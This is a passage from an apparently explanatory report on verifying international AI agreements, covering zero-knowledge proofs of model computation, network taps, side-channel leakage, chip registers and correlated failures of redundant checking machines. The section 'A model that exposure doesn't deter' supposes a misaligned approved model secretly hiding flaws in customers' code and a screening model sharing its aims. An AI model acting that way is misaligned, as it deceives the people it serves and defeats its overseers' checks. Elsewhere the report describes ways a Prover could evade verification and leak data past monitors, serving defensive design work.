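The Prover first commits to the model's weights, then expresses the model's calculation as a set of equations over whole numbers, usually the remainders after division by a large prime. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the two main tools for proving that the equations hold. Lookup tables list the permitted inputs and outputs of functions that are awkward to express as arithmetic. The sumcheck protocol suits matrix multiplication because every entry of a matrix product is a long sum.

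Suppose the Prover claims that four hidden numbers, 3, 5, 7 and 2, add up to 17. The first two add up to 8 and the last two to 9. The Prover sends the formula 8 + X, which equals 8 at X = 0 and 9 at X = 1. The Verifier confirms that 8 + 9 = 17 and picks a random value, say X = 4, where the formula gives 12. The Prover must now prove that 12 is correct, which is a claim about a sum with half as many terms.

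If the Prover had claimed a total of 18, it would have needed a false formula, such as 8 + 2X. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random X almost always leaves the Prover with another false claim to defend, in this case 16 instead of 12. In the last round, the Verifier checks a single value against the Prover's original commitment. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Zero-knowledge versions also disguise the intermediate messages, because partial sums like 8 and 9 would reveal something about the hidden numbers.

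### What proofs cost

Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one is slow. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The Prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The proving fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

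Cankaya bases his estimates on zkLLM's 803 seconds per proof, a 2024 result from one Nvidia A100. The table extends them to other numbers of chips in his reference fleet, again for a day without a failed proof:

| Chips producing proofs | Share of fleet | Proofs a day, 13 billion parameters | Violation rate excluded at 95% confidence | Proofs a day, model 100 times larger | Violation rate excluded at 95% confidence |
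|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | 0.28% | 110 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | 0.028% | 1,100 | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 0.0028% | 11,000 | 0.028% |

The columns for the larger model assume that proving time grows with the square root of the model's size, as it roughly did for zkLLM up to 13 billion parameters. This is a long extrapolation, and it covers only proving time, not memory. Xia and colleagues' fine-tuning proof for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has, though it finished on an 80-gigabyte one. They also estimate that their modified version of zkLLM's public code would take about 25 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on their hardware. The setups differ too much for this to contradict the original figure, but it suggests that the times in the table could be too low.

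Later systems have reported these costs for running a model, according to Xia and colleagues:

| System | Year | Model | Seconds per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 | one A100 |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | 0.68 | server processor |
| DeepProve | 2026 | GPT-2 | 0.34–0.47 | server processor |
| zkAgent | 2026 | GPT-2 | 0.30 | server processor |
| Attestable | 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 | one H100 |

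The systems differ in security level, precision and text length, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and the version DeepProve used has only 124 million parameters. The Attestable figure would be a large advance, but it comes from the vendor's blog and hasn't been peer reviewed. Producing 3,000 proofs a day of 2,048 tokens each would need about 28 chips at zkLLM's speed and two at Attestable's claimed speed.

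Proofs of training are much further from practical use. VeriLoRA (2026) takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of light fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. It proposes committing to intermediate results during the run and proving only random samples of the steps that the Verifier challenges. It estimates this would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, excluding the cost of the proofs. The design is a blueprint with 13 open problems, and the paper expects a deployable proof of concept to take about three years.

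### What the Verifier still has to trust

The methods leave the Verifier dependent on different components. The table assumes that the committed records are genuine and that rounding causes no trouble:

| Method | Cut sets for correctness | Verifier's devices that read the Prover's data |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with one executor | {instructor}, {executor} | instructor and executor |
| Comparison with two different executors | {instructor}, {executor A, executor B} | instructor and both executors |
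| Instructor checks all the arithmetic | {instructor} | instructor and executor |
| Zero-knowledge proof | {checking program}, {setup, if there is one} | none |

Some proof systems need a setup step before first use, in which someone generates secret numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs, so rivals would have to either generate the numbers jointly or choose a system that doesn't need them, such as the one in *NanoZK* (2026). That system's security depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers can't solve at the sizes used but a large quantum computer could. Proof systems based on hashes should resist quantum computers, but their proofs are larger.

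The checking program can be small and open, but it has to check the right statement. Xia and colleagues tested a modified version of the zkLLM code in which a proof still passed after someone changed the weights, because nothing tied the weights' values to the proved claim. They describe this as a limitation of that code. A treaty system with the same flaw would accept an answer from an unapproved model.

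### Whether the proved computation is the one that ran

A valid proof shows that a particular model, given a particular input, produces a particular output. It doesn't show that the Prover's servers did that calculation when the Prover claims they did, or that they did nothing else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that if all the commitments come from the Prover, it could invent a consistent set of records for "phantom computations". They therefore propose comparing the records with hashes from network taps that the auditor controls.

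With an honest tap, the Prover can't invent an answer after the fact, because the output in the proof has to match the text that left the building. If it matches, it may not matter which chip produced it. But existing systems prove a whole-number version of the model, which may not match the original exactly. Cankaya notes that the average difference is small. On one standard measure of how well a model predicts text, the conversion changed the score of a 13-billion-parameter model from 6.520 to 6.528. The two versions could still pick different tokens in a particular answer, and one different token can change everything the model writes after it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the chips' actual rounded arithmetic instead, but that part of their design hasn't been built either.

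The Verifier might try to rule out hidden work by adding up the computing the Prover has proved and comparing it with what the chips can do. Xia and colleagues describe an attack that would undermine this, in which a developer chooses the weights of a large model so that its calculation reduces to that of a much smaller one. A proof for the large model remains valid, even though the servers can get the same answers with far less work. The Prover could declare such a model, pass the safety tests easily because the model is weak, and use the spare capacity to train something else. The Verifier would still need physical evidence of what the chips were doing to detect this, which no proof about the declared work can supply.

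## The case that trust has only moved

A network tap's record is reliable only if all the data passes through the tap, which depends on walls, cables, power lines and the people who guard them. Recomputation and proofs can test the record, but they can't detect a second cable that bypasses the tap. Even perfect checks in every declared data centre can't detect one that the Prover has kept secret, so the Verifier also needs a complete register of AI chips. A critic can therefore argue that the designers have only moved trust from a chip that is hard to inspect to many places and people that are hard to watch.

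In every design that relies on a tap, a single route out of the building that the tap doesn't record can break correctness, even if the Verifier checks the record with zero-knowledge proofs. A guarantee processor beside each AI chip would be less exposed, because it would monitor the computation directly, whichever route the results took afterwards. Using a tap instead of that processor does move trust from chips to the physical security of the building.

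Cankaya accepts the dependence and calls physical security a prerequisite. He expects guards and random inspections to be the main defence against tampering with the supply chain, the construction or the installed equipment.

### What each side has to assume about the building

In his plan, guards or instruments continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the cabling of the taps, any suspicious radio or sound from the servers, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Inspectors check random samples of the optical parts, seals and sensors from time to time. If any of the following assumptions is wrong, at least one side loses what it needs from the system:

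| Assumption | Who must be trustworthy | What failure could cost |
|---|---|---|
| The tap is the only way out of the servers | The Verifier's inspectors and sensors | Forbidden work leaves unrecorded, and later checks still pass |
| The evaluation environment has no hidden way out | The Prover's builders and guards | The Verifier obtains weights or customer data |
| Both sides can inspect the optical parts | Each side's own inspectors and laboratory | A doctored splitter hides altered hashes from the Verifier or outgoing secrets from the Prover |
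| Someone watches every visitor | Guards from both sides | A visitor bypasses a tap, or carries out a device full of stored data |
| Installation was honest | The crew and its supervisors | A bypass or transmitter is in place from the first day |
| The register lists every AI chip | Chip factories and those who audit them | The Prover breaks the rules somewhere else |

The two sides can cross-check people much as they cross-check devices. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, host representatives accompany inspectors throughout their visit. Cankaya suggests that the Prover could insist on inspection teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. A briber would then have to corrupt several people instead of one. States also have long experience vetting guards, and every state can supply its own guards, while few can make their own advanced chips.

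Installation is harder to secure. Cankaya leaves secure setup for later work and lists how to install and power the taps among the open questions. Nuclear inspectors visit plants during construction to make sure nobody adds hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for data centres. But Cankaya wants a system that can go into existing data centres within weeks or months. The Prover will have finished those buildings before the first inspector arrives, so the Verifier will have to search a structure that its opponent had years to prepare.

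### How much could get past the tap

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the ways data could leave a group of servers without passing through the monitored fibre. The target is to limit this leakage to a few kilobits a second, which is far cheaper than stopping it entirely.

A formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, limits what any such channel can carry:

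C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The defender can weaken the signal with metal walls and filters, or add noise with a jammer. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide radio band to one kilobit per second, the signal at the receiver must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 decibels below it.

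| Route | Rate without defences | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100 kilobits a second through a concrete wall | Metal enclosure, jamming, radio sensors |
| Sound in air | 180 kilobits a second at 6 metres | Metal sheets, sensors, added noise |
| Vibration in solids | 17 megabits a second through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps between racks, soft mountings |
| Power cables | Several megabits a second | Filters, added noise |
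| Cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits a second or more | A break where the water falls through air, electrical grounding |
| Hidden signals in known fibres | Not estimated | Verifier's equipment converts and re-sends the light |

The rates for sound and vibration come from experiments with purpose-built equipment, which an inspector might find. The power-cable figure is a minimum, since even household devices can send data over power lines, and the cooling-water figure is MIRI's own estimate. The radio figure is more worrying because the experiment behind it needed only ordinary computer memory.

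Some high-security enclosures already weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. But an enclosure for AI servers needs openings for cooling, power and many cables, which make that standard hard to meet. MIRI therefore proposes a cheap sheet-metal enclosure with a jammer inside. The Verifier's sensor could subtract the jammer's noise because it would have the exact jamming signal, which a hidden receiver would lack. Researchers have used this method with ordinary radios to remove all but about one part in 8,000 of the noise.

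Power cables are the hardest to secure. Even filters built to secret NSA standards usually let through frequencies of a few kilohertz. MIRI calculates that the 64 power cables of an eight-rack unit could still carry up to 4.3 megabits a second in total, about a thousand times the target. Adding noise that only the Verifier can subtract might reduce each cable to tens of bits a second. At 30 bits a second each, all 64 would carry about 2 kilobits a second.

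MIRI estimates that the equipment for such a unit would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of its racks. Guards and inspections are extra and could easily cost more than the equipment. Taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time. The estimates rest on three weeks of research, and MIRI expects that before governments rely on the design, they will want a prototype that specialists have tried to defeat.

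### How much leakage each side can tolerate

At 5 kilobits a second, copying a 70-billion-parameter model would take about three and a half years, even at one byte per parameter. Training one model across several enclosures would be impossible at that speed with the usual methods, because the chips have to exchange far more data.

Text needs much less capacity. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 18 bits, so 5 kilobits a second can carry about 80,000 answers a day, at 300 tokens each. The limit also applies to each enclosure separately. Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 chips would fill about 350 eight-rack enclosures, which could together leak up to 28 million answers a day, just under 0.2% of the fleet's output. A real Prover would leak less, because it would also have to hide from the sensors and get its requests in. But a leak too slow to steal a model could still carry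 the answers for a fraud or propaganda campaign.

One of Cankaya's optional defences is to wipe the servers' memory. The Verifier fills it with random data, then demands randomly chosen pieces back too quickly for the Prover to fetch them from elsewhere. If the memory is full of the Verifier's data, it has no room for a hidden model. Wiping a unit's working memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its discs would take hours. Wiping doesn't help when the Prover uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because the approved model is supposed to be on the servers. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to catch.

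The tolerance for leaks is far lower in the evaluation environment, where Cankaya warns that even "single-digit bits" could be consequential. Three bits could tell the Verifier which of eight suspected laboratories sent a request. At 5 kilobits a second, the limit for the main servers, ten bits leak in two milliseconds. To keep an always-open channel below ten bits a day, the Prover would have to limit it to about 0.0001 bits a second, which is some 40 million times stricter. A test can only show that any leak was too small for the instruments to detect, so the Prover could never be certain it had succeeded.

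The environment does have two advantages. It is so small that the Prover could afford enclosures and hand-built filters that nobody could produce for thousands of racks. Its enclosures also protect the Prover, so the Prover can build them itself. In the rest of the data centre, the enclosures protect the Verifier, which has to make them work inside its opponent's building.

### Whether a building is easier to inspect than a chip

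The designers' best reply is that people can inspect cables and glass parts such as the splitters, but nobody knows how to show that an advanced chip has no hidden circuit.

This is convincing for the parts that inspectors know about. But they also have to establish that there are no parts they don't know about, and an optical fibre less than a millimetre thick could be inside almost any solid object. Cankaya's remark about chips, that "proving a negative is inherently challenging", also applies to buildings.

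Still, buildings are easier to inspect than chips in some ways. A team can search a room repeatedly without destroying it, and the Verifier can add a new type of sensor after learning of a new type of leak. Jamming can also limit a channel that nobody has found, while no equivalent defense exists for a circuit hidden in a chip.

The designers also argue that inspections can be random and unannounced. As with chips, this works much better against widespread tampering than against a single alteration. The reference fleet would fill about 2,800 racks. If the Prover had altered a tenth of them, taking apart ten at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one altered rack, provided inspectors recognised the alteration. If it had altered only one, the chance would be about 0.4%. One hidden fibre could carry far more than a few kilobits a second. MIRI is unsure whether complete teardowns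 would favour the inspector or the attacker.

It suggests keeping the sensitivity of some sensors secret, so that the Prover has to assume the worst. That conflicts with Cankaya's plan, in which both sides check that the sensors behave as specified, because the Prover can't check a sensor against a specification it hasn't seen. A sensor that can detect a hidden transmitter might also pick up the Prover's secrets. Cankaya would let the sensors send the Verifier only an alarm, so the Prover would have to guard that connection as carefully as the tap's.

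### Chips that nobody declared

In the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, one commenter objected that the system fails if a government and its companies can build data centres that the Verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, but said the problem was outside the scope of his design and needed political solutions more than technical ones.

Other schemes share this limitation, even those that use chips designed to refuse forbidden work. Such chips would refuse it in a secret data centre too, but Baker and colleagues point out that someone would first have to find every chip factory, and perhaps the older chips that lack the feature.

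All of the schemes still share a limit. Baker and colleagues reason that a Prover will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so a system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If the taps would catch 99% of violations in declared data centres but the Verifier had a 40% chance of finding a secret one, the Prover would build a secret one, and the system's chance of detecting the violation would be about 40%.

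Baker and colleagues propose looking for missing chips by tracking random samples from the factory to their destruction. Forecasters expected Nvidia to ship up to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024. If inspectors ask to see a random 3,000 of them and find every one, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1%, or 2,000 chips, are missing. But inspectors can sample only registered chips, so they would also have to audit the factory's output to look for batches it never registered. Chips sold before the agreement are even harder to trace.

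Another commenter asked whether Cankaya's design would rule out training a model across several data centres, and suggested requiring the hash of the data leaving one site to match the hash of the data arriving at the next. That would stop a secret third site from contributing to the training run, although the site might still receive a copy of the model. Cankaya replied that such links carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure, but that the Verifier could tap them at random moments the Prover can't predict. He expects the next very large data centres to make training across sites unnecessary. Harack and colleagues instead plan on the assumption that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, the Verifier has to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

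Operators might also move work off monitored hardware because monitoring is a burden. One commenter argued that exact recomputation would force data centres to freeze their software and give up speed, which would drive both honest and forbidden work to other machines. Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions, and the commenter then withdrew the point for running models but not for training them. Where the rules cover every large operator, moving a large workload out of sight takes undeclared chips, so the objection again depends on how complete the register is. Baker and colleagues count all the chips under one owner's control, even if they are spread over many sites. This closes a loophole in the rules, but the Verifier still has to find the sites.

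### What evidence from outside can add

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a state could look for a large secret data centre by checking infrared satellite images for its heat, or by checking for unexplained electricity use, chip imports and payments. It also gives a way to evade each method. The Prover could build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, place the data centre inside a power plant, make its own chips, or pay through shell companies.

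Harack and colleagues say that such one-sided methods show only the broad shape of what another state is doing. That may be enough for an undeclared data centre, because the site itself breaks the agreement and the Verifier doesn't have to know what ran there.

People may be a better source of evidence than satellites. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding most of those who built and maintained the data centres. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work also help protect the walls and cables, because a Prover would need people to hide a fibre or replace a tap.

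Whistleblowing works best when someone can protect the whistleblower. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch and received $83 million in awards from the American government. When the government is the violator, it can stop employees from contacting the Verifier. Regular in-person interviews would make this harder, but the Prover would have to agree to them.

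Suppose satellites have a 40% chance of revealing a secret site, staff 30% and chip records 50%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, since a small, carefully vetted team could defeat both interviews and whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people a developer needs, which would weaken this kind of evidence further. Such evidence is also least useful against small violations, which take few people and little power.

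### A model that exposure doesn't deter

Cankaya's threat model has two adversaries, both coalitions of people. A commenter pointed out that the AI model could be a third. Suppose the Prover honestly runs an approved model that is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and the model hides a flaw in code it writes for a customer. The tap records the real output, and recomputation reproduces it exactly, because the approved model did write it. Only screening the content could reveal the flaw.

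Fear of exposure may not help either. A covert adversary avoids cheating because it would suffer if caught, but a misaligned model might not care what happens after it is caught, or might need to succeed only once. The agreement could hold the Prover responsible for its models' behaviour, giving it a reason to test them carefully. But this wouldn't deter the model, and the developer couldn't disclose an aim it didn't know the model had.

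The system would still be of some use, because the committed records would let investigators trace what the model had written and screen it again with better software. Cankaya's example rules would also require developers to test models before using them and to keep the models' written reasoning readable by people. He lists detecting AI systems that hide malicious actions in their output as an open research question.

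Cankaya suggests that language models could do the screening, which would add another weakness. An inspector model trained similarly to the model it was checking might overlook the same flaws or share its aims.

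## Whether separately built machines fail separately

Separately built machines can share a weakness. The evaluation environment compares the verdicts of several machines so that an attacker has to defeat each one separately. If the same flaw lets an attacker compromise several of them, those machines can all return the same false verdict, and the comparison won't reveal the error. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes supposedly independent devices fail together.

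Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of subverting any given machine. If the risks are independent, the chance of subverting three machines is 0.1³, or 0.001. Now suppose that a fifth of the risk comes from something all the machines share, such as a flaw in a software library. The attacker then has a 0.02 chance of subverting every machine at once through that flaw, and a separate 0.08 chance of subverting each machine in some other way. The chance of subverting all three is now about 0.02 + 0.08³, or 0.0205, which is about twenty times higher than if the risks were independent.

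For n machines that each fail with probability p, where a share β of the risk is common to all of them, the chance is roughly

P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

Adding machines shrinks only the second term. With p = 10%, the results are:

| Machines | No shared risk | 1% of risk shared | 20% of risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
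| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The row for two machines matters most in the three-machine environment, because a Prover that wants a false "compliant" verdict already controls its own machine and needs only the other two to fail. Adding the third party's machine to the Verifier's cuts the risk tenfold if the two share nothing, but only about fourfold if they share a fifth of their risk. In cut-set terms, the shared flaw is enough to break correctness, while the failure of just one of the two machines is not.

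### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best evidence on shared weaknesses comes from software. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

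Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

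Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs failed on the same tests even when their programmers had studied at different universities. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when chance would have produced about two joint failures. Another program from Virginia failed only twice in the million tests, and both times the same program from Irvine failed too.

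Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Knight and Leveson didn't think ambiguities in the specification had caused any of the shared faults.

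### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the test should be whether programs fail on the same inputs, because a voter compares outputs. Different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for such shared failures. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, later published by Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy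 for improving reliability*. That study also found that failures were not independent, even though its programmers had used a method close to UCLA's and one of the critics was on the team.

A critic also objected that voting gives a wrong result only if most of the programs make the same error, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted any failures that coincided. They replied that a system that gives no result has failed too. That is true of a flight computer, but the objection applies better to a treaty, because the evaluation environment can safely withhold a verdict when its machines disagree. It helps little, however, when the only possible verdicts are "compliant" and "non-compliant", because two machines that are both wrong will then agree.

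Redundancy helped even though the failures were correlated. Groups of three programs from the 1986 experiment failed on about 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%.

### Why people working apart make the same mistakes

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, review the theory that followed. Eckhardt and Lee showed that independence can't be taken for granted even when programmers never communicate. Their model can be put in terms of θ(x), the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals

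E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second, the variance, is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. They instead fail together on 0.1%, because all the failures fall among the hard inputs.

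Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. If the methods make different inputs hard, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be zero or even negative. In principle, deliberately using different methods could therefore make joint failures rarer than they would be under independence, which merely keeping the teams apart can't do.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, using several companies' models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still reduced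 the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all three. If the parties to a treaty use the same AI models to write their verification software, they could lose much of the benefit of writing it separately.

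Testing can't establish how independently very reliable machines fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Ruling out a joint failure rate above one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a joint failure, by the same rule of thumb as for sampled records.

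### When an attacker chooses the input

Aircraft makers have used dissimilar computers for decades. On the Airbus A310, two different programs on separate processors control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. The Boeing 777's main flight computer combines different processors, dissimilar software and majority voting. Such precautions have limits even against accidents. Knight and Leveson cite a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in use in Europe. They also cite an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

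These systems are evidence about accidental faults, but an attacker would search for an input that defeats every computer. In the 1986 experiment, only 0.13% of random inputs made two or more programs fail together, but an attacker who knew one of those inputs could use it every time. In Knight and Leveson's data, 36 of the 162 pairs with one program from each university failed together at least once. A pair that shares only one such input is about as vulnerable to an attacker as a pair that shares 325.

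The Prover is well placed to exploit a shared weakness because it supplies the records that the evaluation environment checks. It can't choose which records the Verifier challenges, but it could put the same trigger in every record it wants to hide. The attacker has to make the machines produce plausible false results. Cankaya points out that disabling the Verifier's hardware wouldn't be enough, since the Verifier would notice missing results.

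In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues altered copies of one program so that no single input in a given class of attacks could compromise every copy, rather than hoping that separate teams would make different mistakes. For example, one copy might keep all its data at memory addresses beginning with 0 and the other at addresses beginning with 1. An attack that names a particular address can be valid in only one copy, so the other copy will behave differently and the monitor will detect the difference, even if the attacker knows how the copies differ.

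The guarantee covers only the kinds of attack the copies were designed to resist. The 2006 prototype by Cox and colleagues dealt with attacks that use absolute memory addresses and attacks that run injected code. Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, extended the method to a class of attacks that corrupt data. None of this helps if the program's logic is wrong, because every copy has the same logic. For example, if a screening program doesn't recognise a fraudulent record, two altered copies of it will both pass that record. Pucella and Schneider (2006), in *Independence from obfuscation*, noted that researchers had often identified which attacks a particular alteration stopped but had said little about how effective diversity was overall.

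### Voting with processors that may be sabotaged

*SAFER PATH*, by Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby of Australia's defence research organisation, applied the idea to hardware. The organisation wanted to use commercial processors without having to prove that they contained no trojans. In the design, three processors run the same program, and a small trusted circuit compares every request they make to read or write memory. The circuit allows a request if at least two of the three agree.

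The prototype had 30 processor cores in ten groups of three. When Beaumont and colleagues made one core in a group misbehave, the other two outvoted it every time and the program continued correctly. When they altered two cores in a group in the same way, the false request went through. The trusted circuit for all 30 cores used less than half as much logic as a single core, which supports trusting only a small checker.

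The experiment showed that voting works if the processors don't share a trojan. But the 30 cores were identical and all sat on one FPGA, so it couldn't show whether processors from different makers would share one. The design instead assumes that the design companies, design tools and factories are independent, so an attacker would need large-scale collusion. It also leaves memory unprotected and ignores malicious software.

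The team's next prototype used three kinds of processor that can't run one another's machine code. In *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* (2013), Beaumont and colleagues compiled the same program separately for each kind and compared only the requests to shared memory. This version stopped whenever one processor's requests differed from the others'. A test calculation took 1,436 seconds, compared with 732 on the slowest processor alone. All three processors still ran on a single FPGA, so a trojan in that chip could have affected them all. The conclusion that different processors are very unlikely to contain matching trojans was again an assumption.

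### Dividing a secret between suppliers

SAFER PATH was also designed to limit what a sabotaged processor could learn. The program moved from one group of processors to another as it ran, so that each saw only part of the data. In a test that expanded an encryption key, no core saw more than 32 consecutive bits of the expanded key. The switching made the program about 2.3 times slower.

A secret that only has to be stored can be divided more thoroughly. To protect an encryption key K, its owner picks two random strings A and B of the same length and computes C = K XOR A XOR B. Secure enclaves from three vendors could then each hold one string. Any two strings reveal nothing about K, so flaws in even two of the enclaves wouldn't expose it.

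Spreading a secret across AMD, Intel and Nvidia enclaves protects against separate flaws, but not against a government that can compel all three vendors. All three are American, so the method would do little to protect a Chinese secret from the United States. Recomputation is also harder to divide than storage, because the machine has to work with the model's weights. The Prover could give each machine only some of the model's layers, but a Verifier that owned several of those machines could combine their layers.

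### What AI machines have in common

Three parties that wanted different AI chips would have few to choose from. Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300X are different designs, but the same Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures both. Different chips can also contain identical parts, because designers often buy ready-made circuit blocks from other companies. Cankaya and colleagues list malicious versions of these blocks among the ways to attack a supply chain, along with swapping the silicon inside a chip's package.

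Machines with different hardware can still fail in the same way if they share software. PyTorch, a widely used library for AI models, runs on chips from several makers, and both Nvidia and AMD base their compilers on an open-source project called LLVM. Three different chips could therefore all run code with the same flaw. The parties could each write their own libraries and compilers, but this would take far more work than writing a program to compare hashes.

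Even machines with no parts in common could fail together, because they would read the same input. Each has to reassemble the Prover's network traffic, interpret its file formats and handle unusual cases, and separate programmers tend to make the same mistakes in this kind of work. An input could also contain a trigger for trojans in several chips, and the splitters would deliver it to every machine. The parties can't avoid this by giving the machines different records, because then they would have nothing to compare.

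Network taps are easier to diversify because their task is simple and fixed. Cankaya would ideally build each tap from several minimal devices with different supply chains and compare their hashes. A hash function also has an exact public definition, so its implementers are less likely to share a misunderstanding of it than of a rule about fraud. He accepts that the programmable machines in the evaluation environment will be larger and easier to attack.

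The 20% in the opening example was invented, and these experiments can't supply a real figure for AI machines. The programs in the experiments failed by accident, whereas the risk that rivals' machines share depends on who could sabotage which parts.

### What a third party could supply

Suppose the United States and China are the rivals, each uses AI chips designed at home, and the third party uses American chips. China then has to assume that the United States may have rigged the third party's machine, so China has no reliable backup for its own machine, whether China is the Prover or the Verifier.

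The third machine would help the United States somewhat in both cases, although a flaw in the shared American design could defeat both the United States' own machine and the backup. When the United States checks a Chinese data centre, another machine that China distrusts would read the centre's data, and only the United States would benefit from the backup.

A third party could instead run each check on one American and one Chinese chip, supervised by an instructor it made itself. A rival would then have to subvert the other's chip as well as its own to get a false result past the comparison. The two governments distrust each other, so they are unlikely to plant the same trojan together. The third party's machine would still be an imperfect backup, because a flaw in the Chinese chip's design could affect both it and China's machine.

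The third party therefore needs to supply the instructor. Its engineers could write the software without seeing either rival's code, but it would have to be careful about where the parts came from. An FPGA would be convenient, but the leading makers, AMD and Altera, are both American. The design tools could also be foreign.

Comparing the machines' results also creates pressure to make the machines more alike. An earlier version of the 1986 experiment produced false alarms because different programs rounded numbers differently, so Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers. Ron and colleagues later traced some of their failures to an ambiguity that this function created. Knight and Leveson complained that the UCLA team, partly to allow comparisons, had specified the algorithms and intermediate results so closely that its programs were practically identical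 in design. The parties to a treaty would face the same pressure, since the simplest way to get matching answers from three AI machines is to give them the same chips, libraries and settings.

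## Whether honest machines can be made to agree

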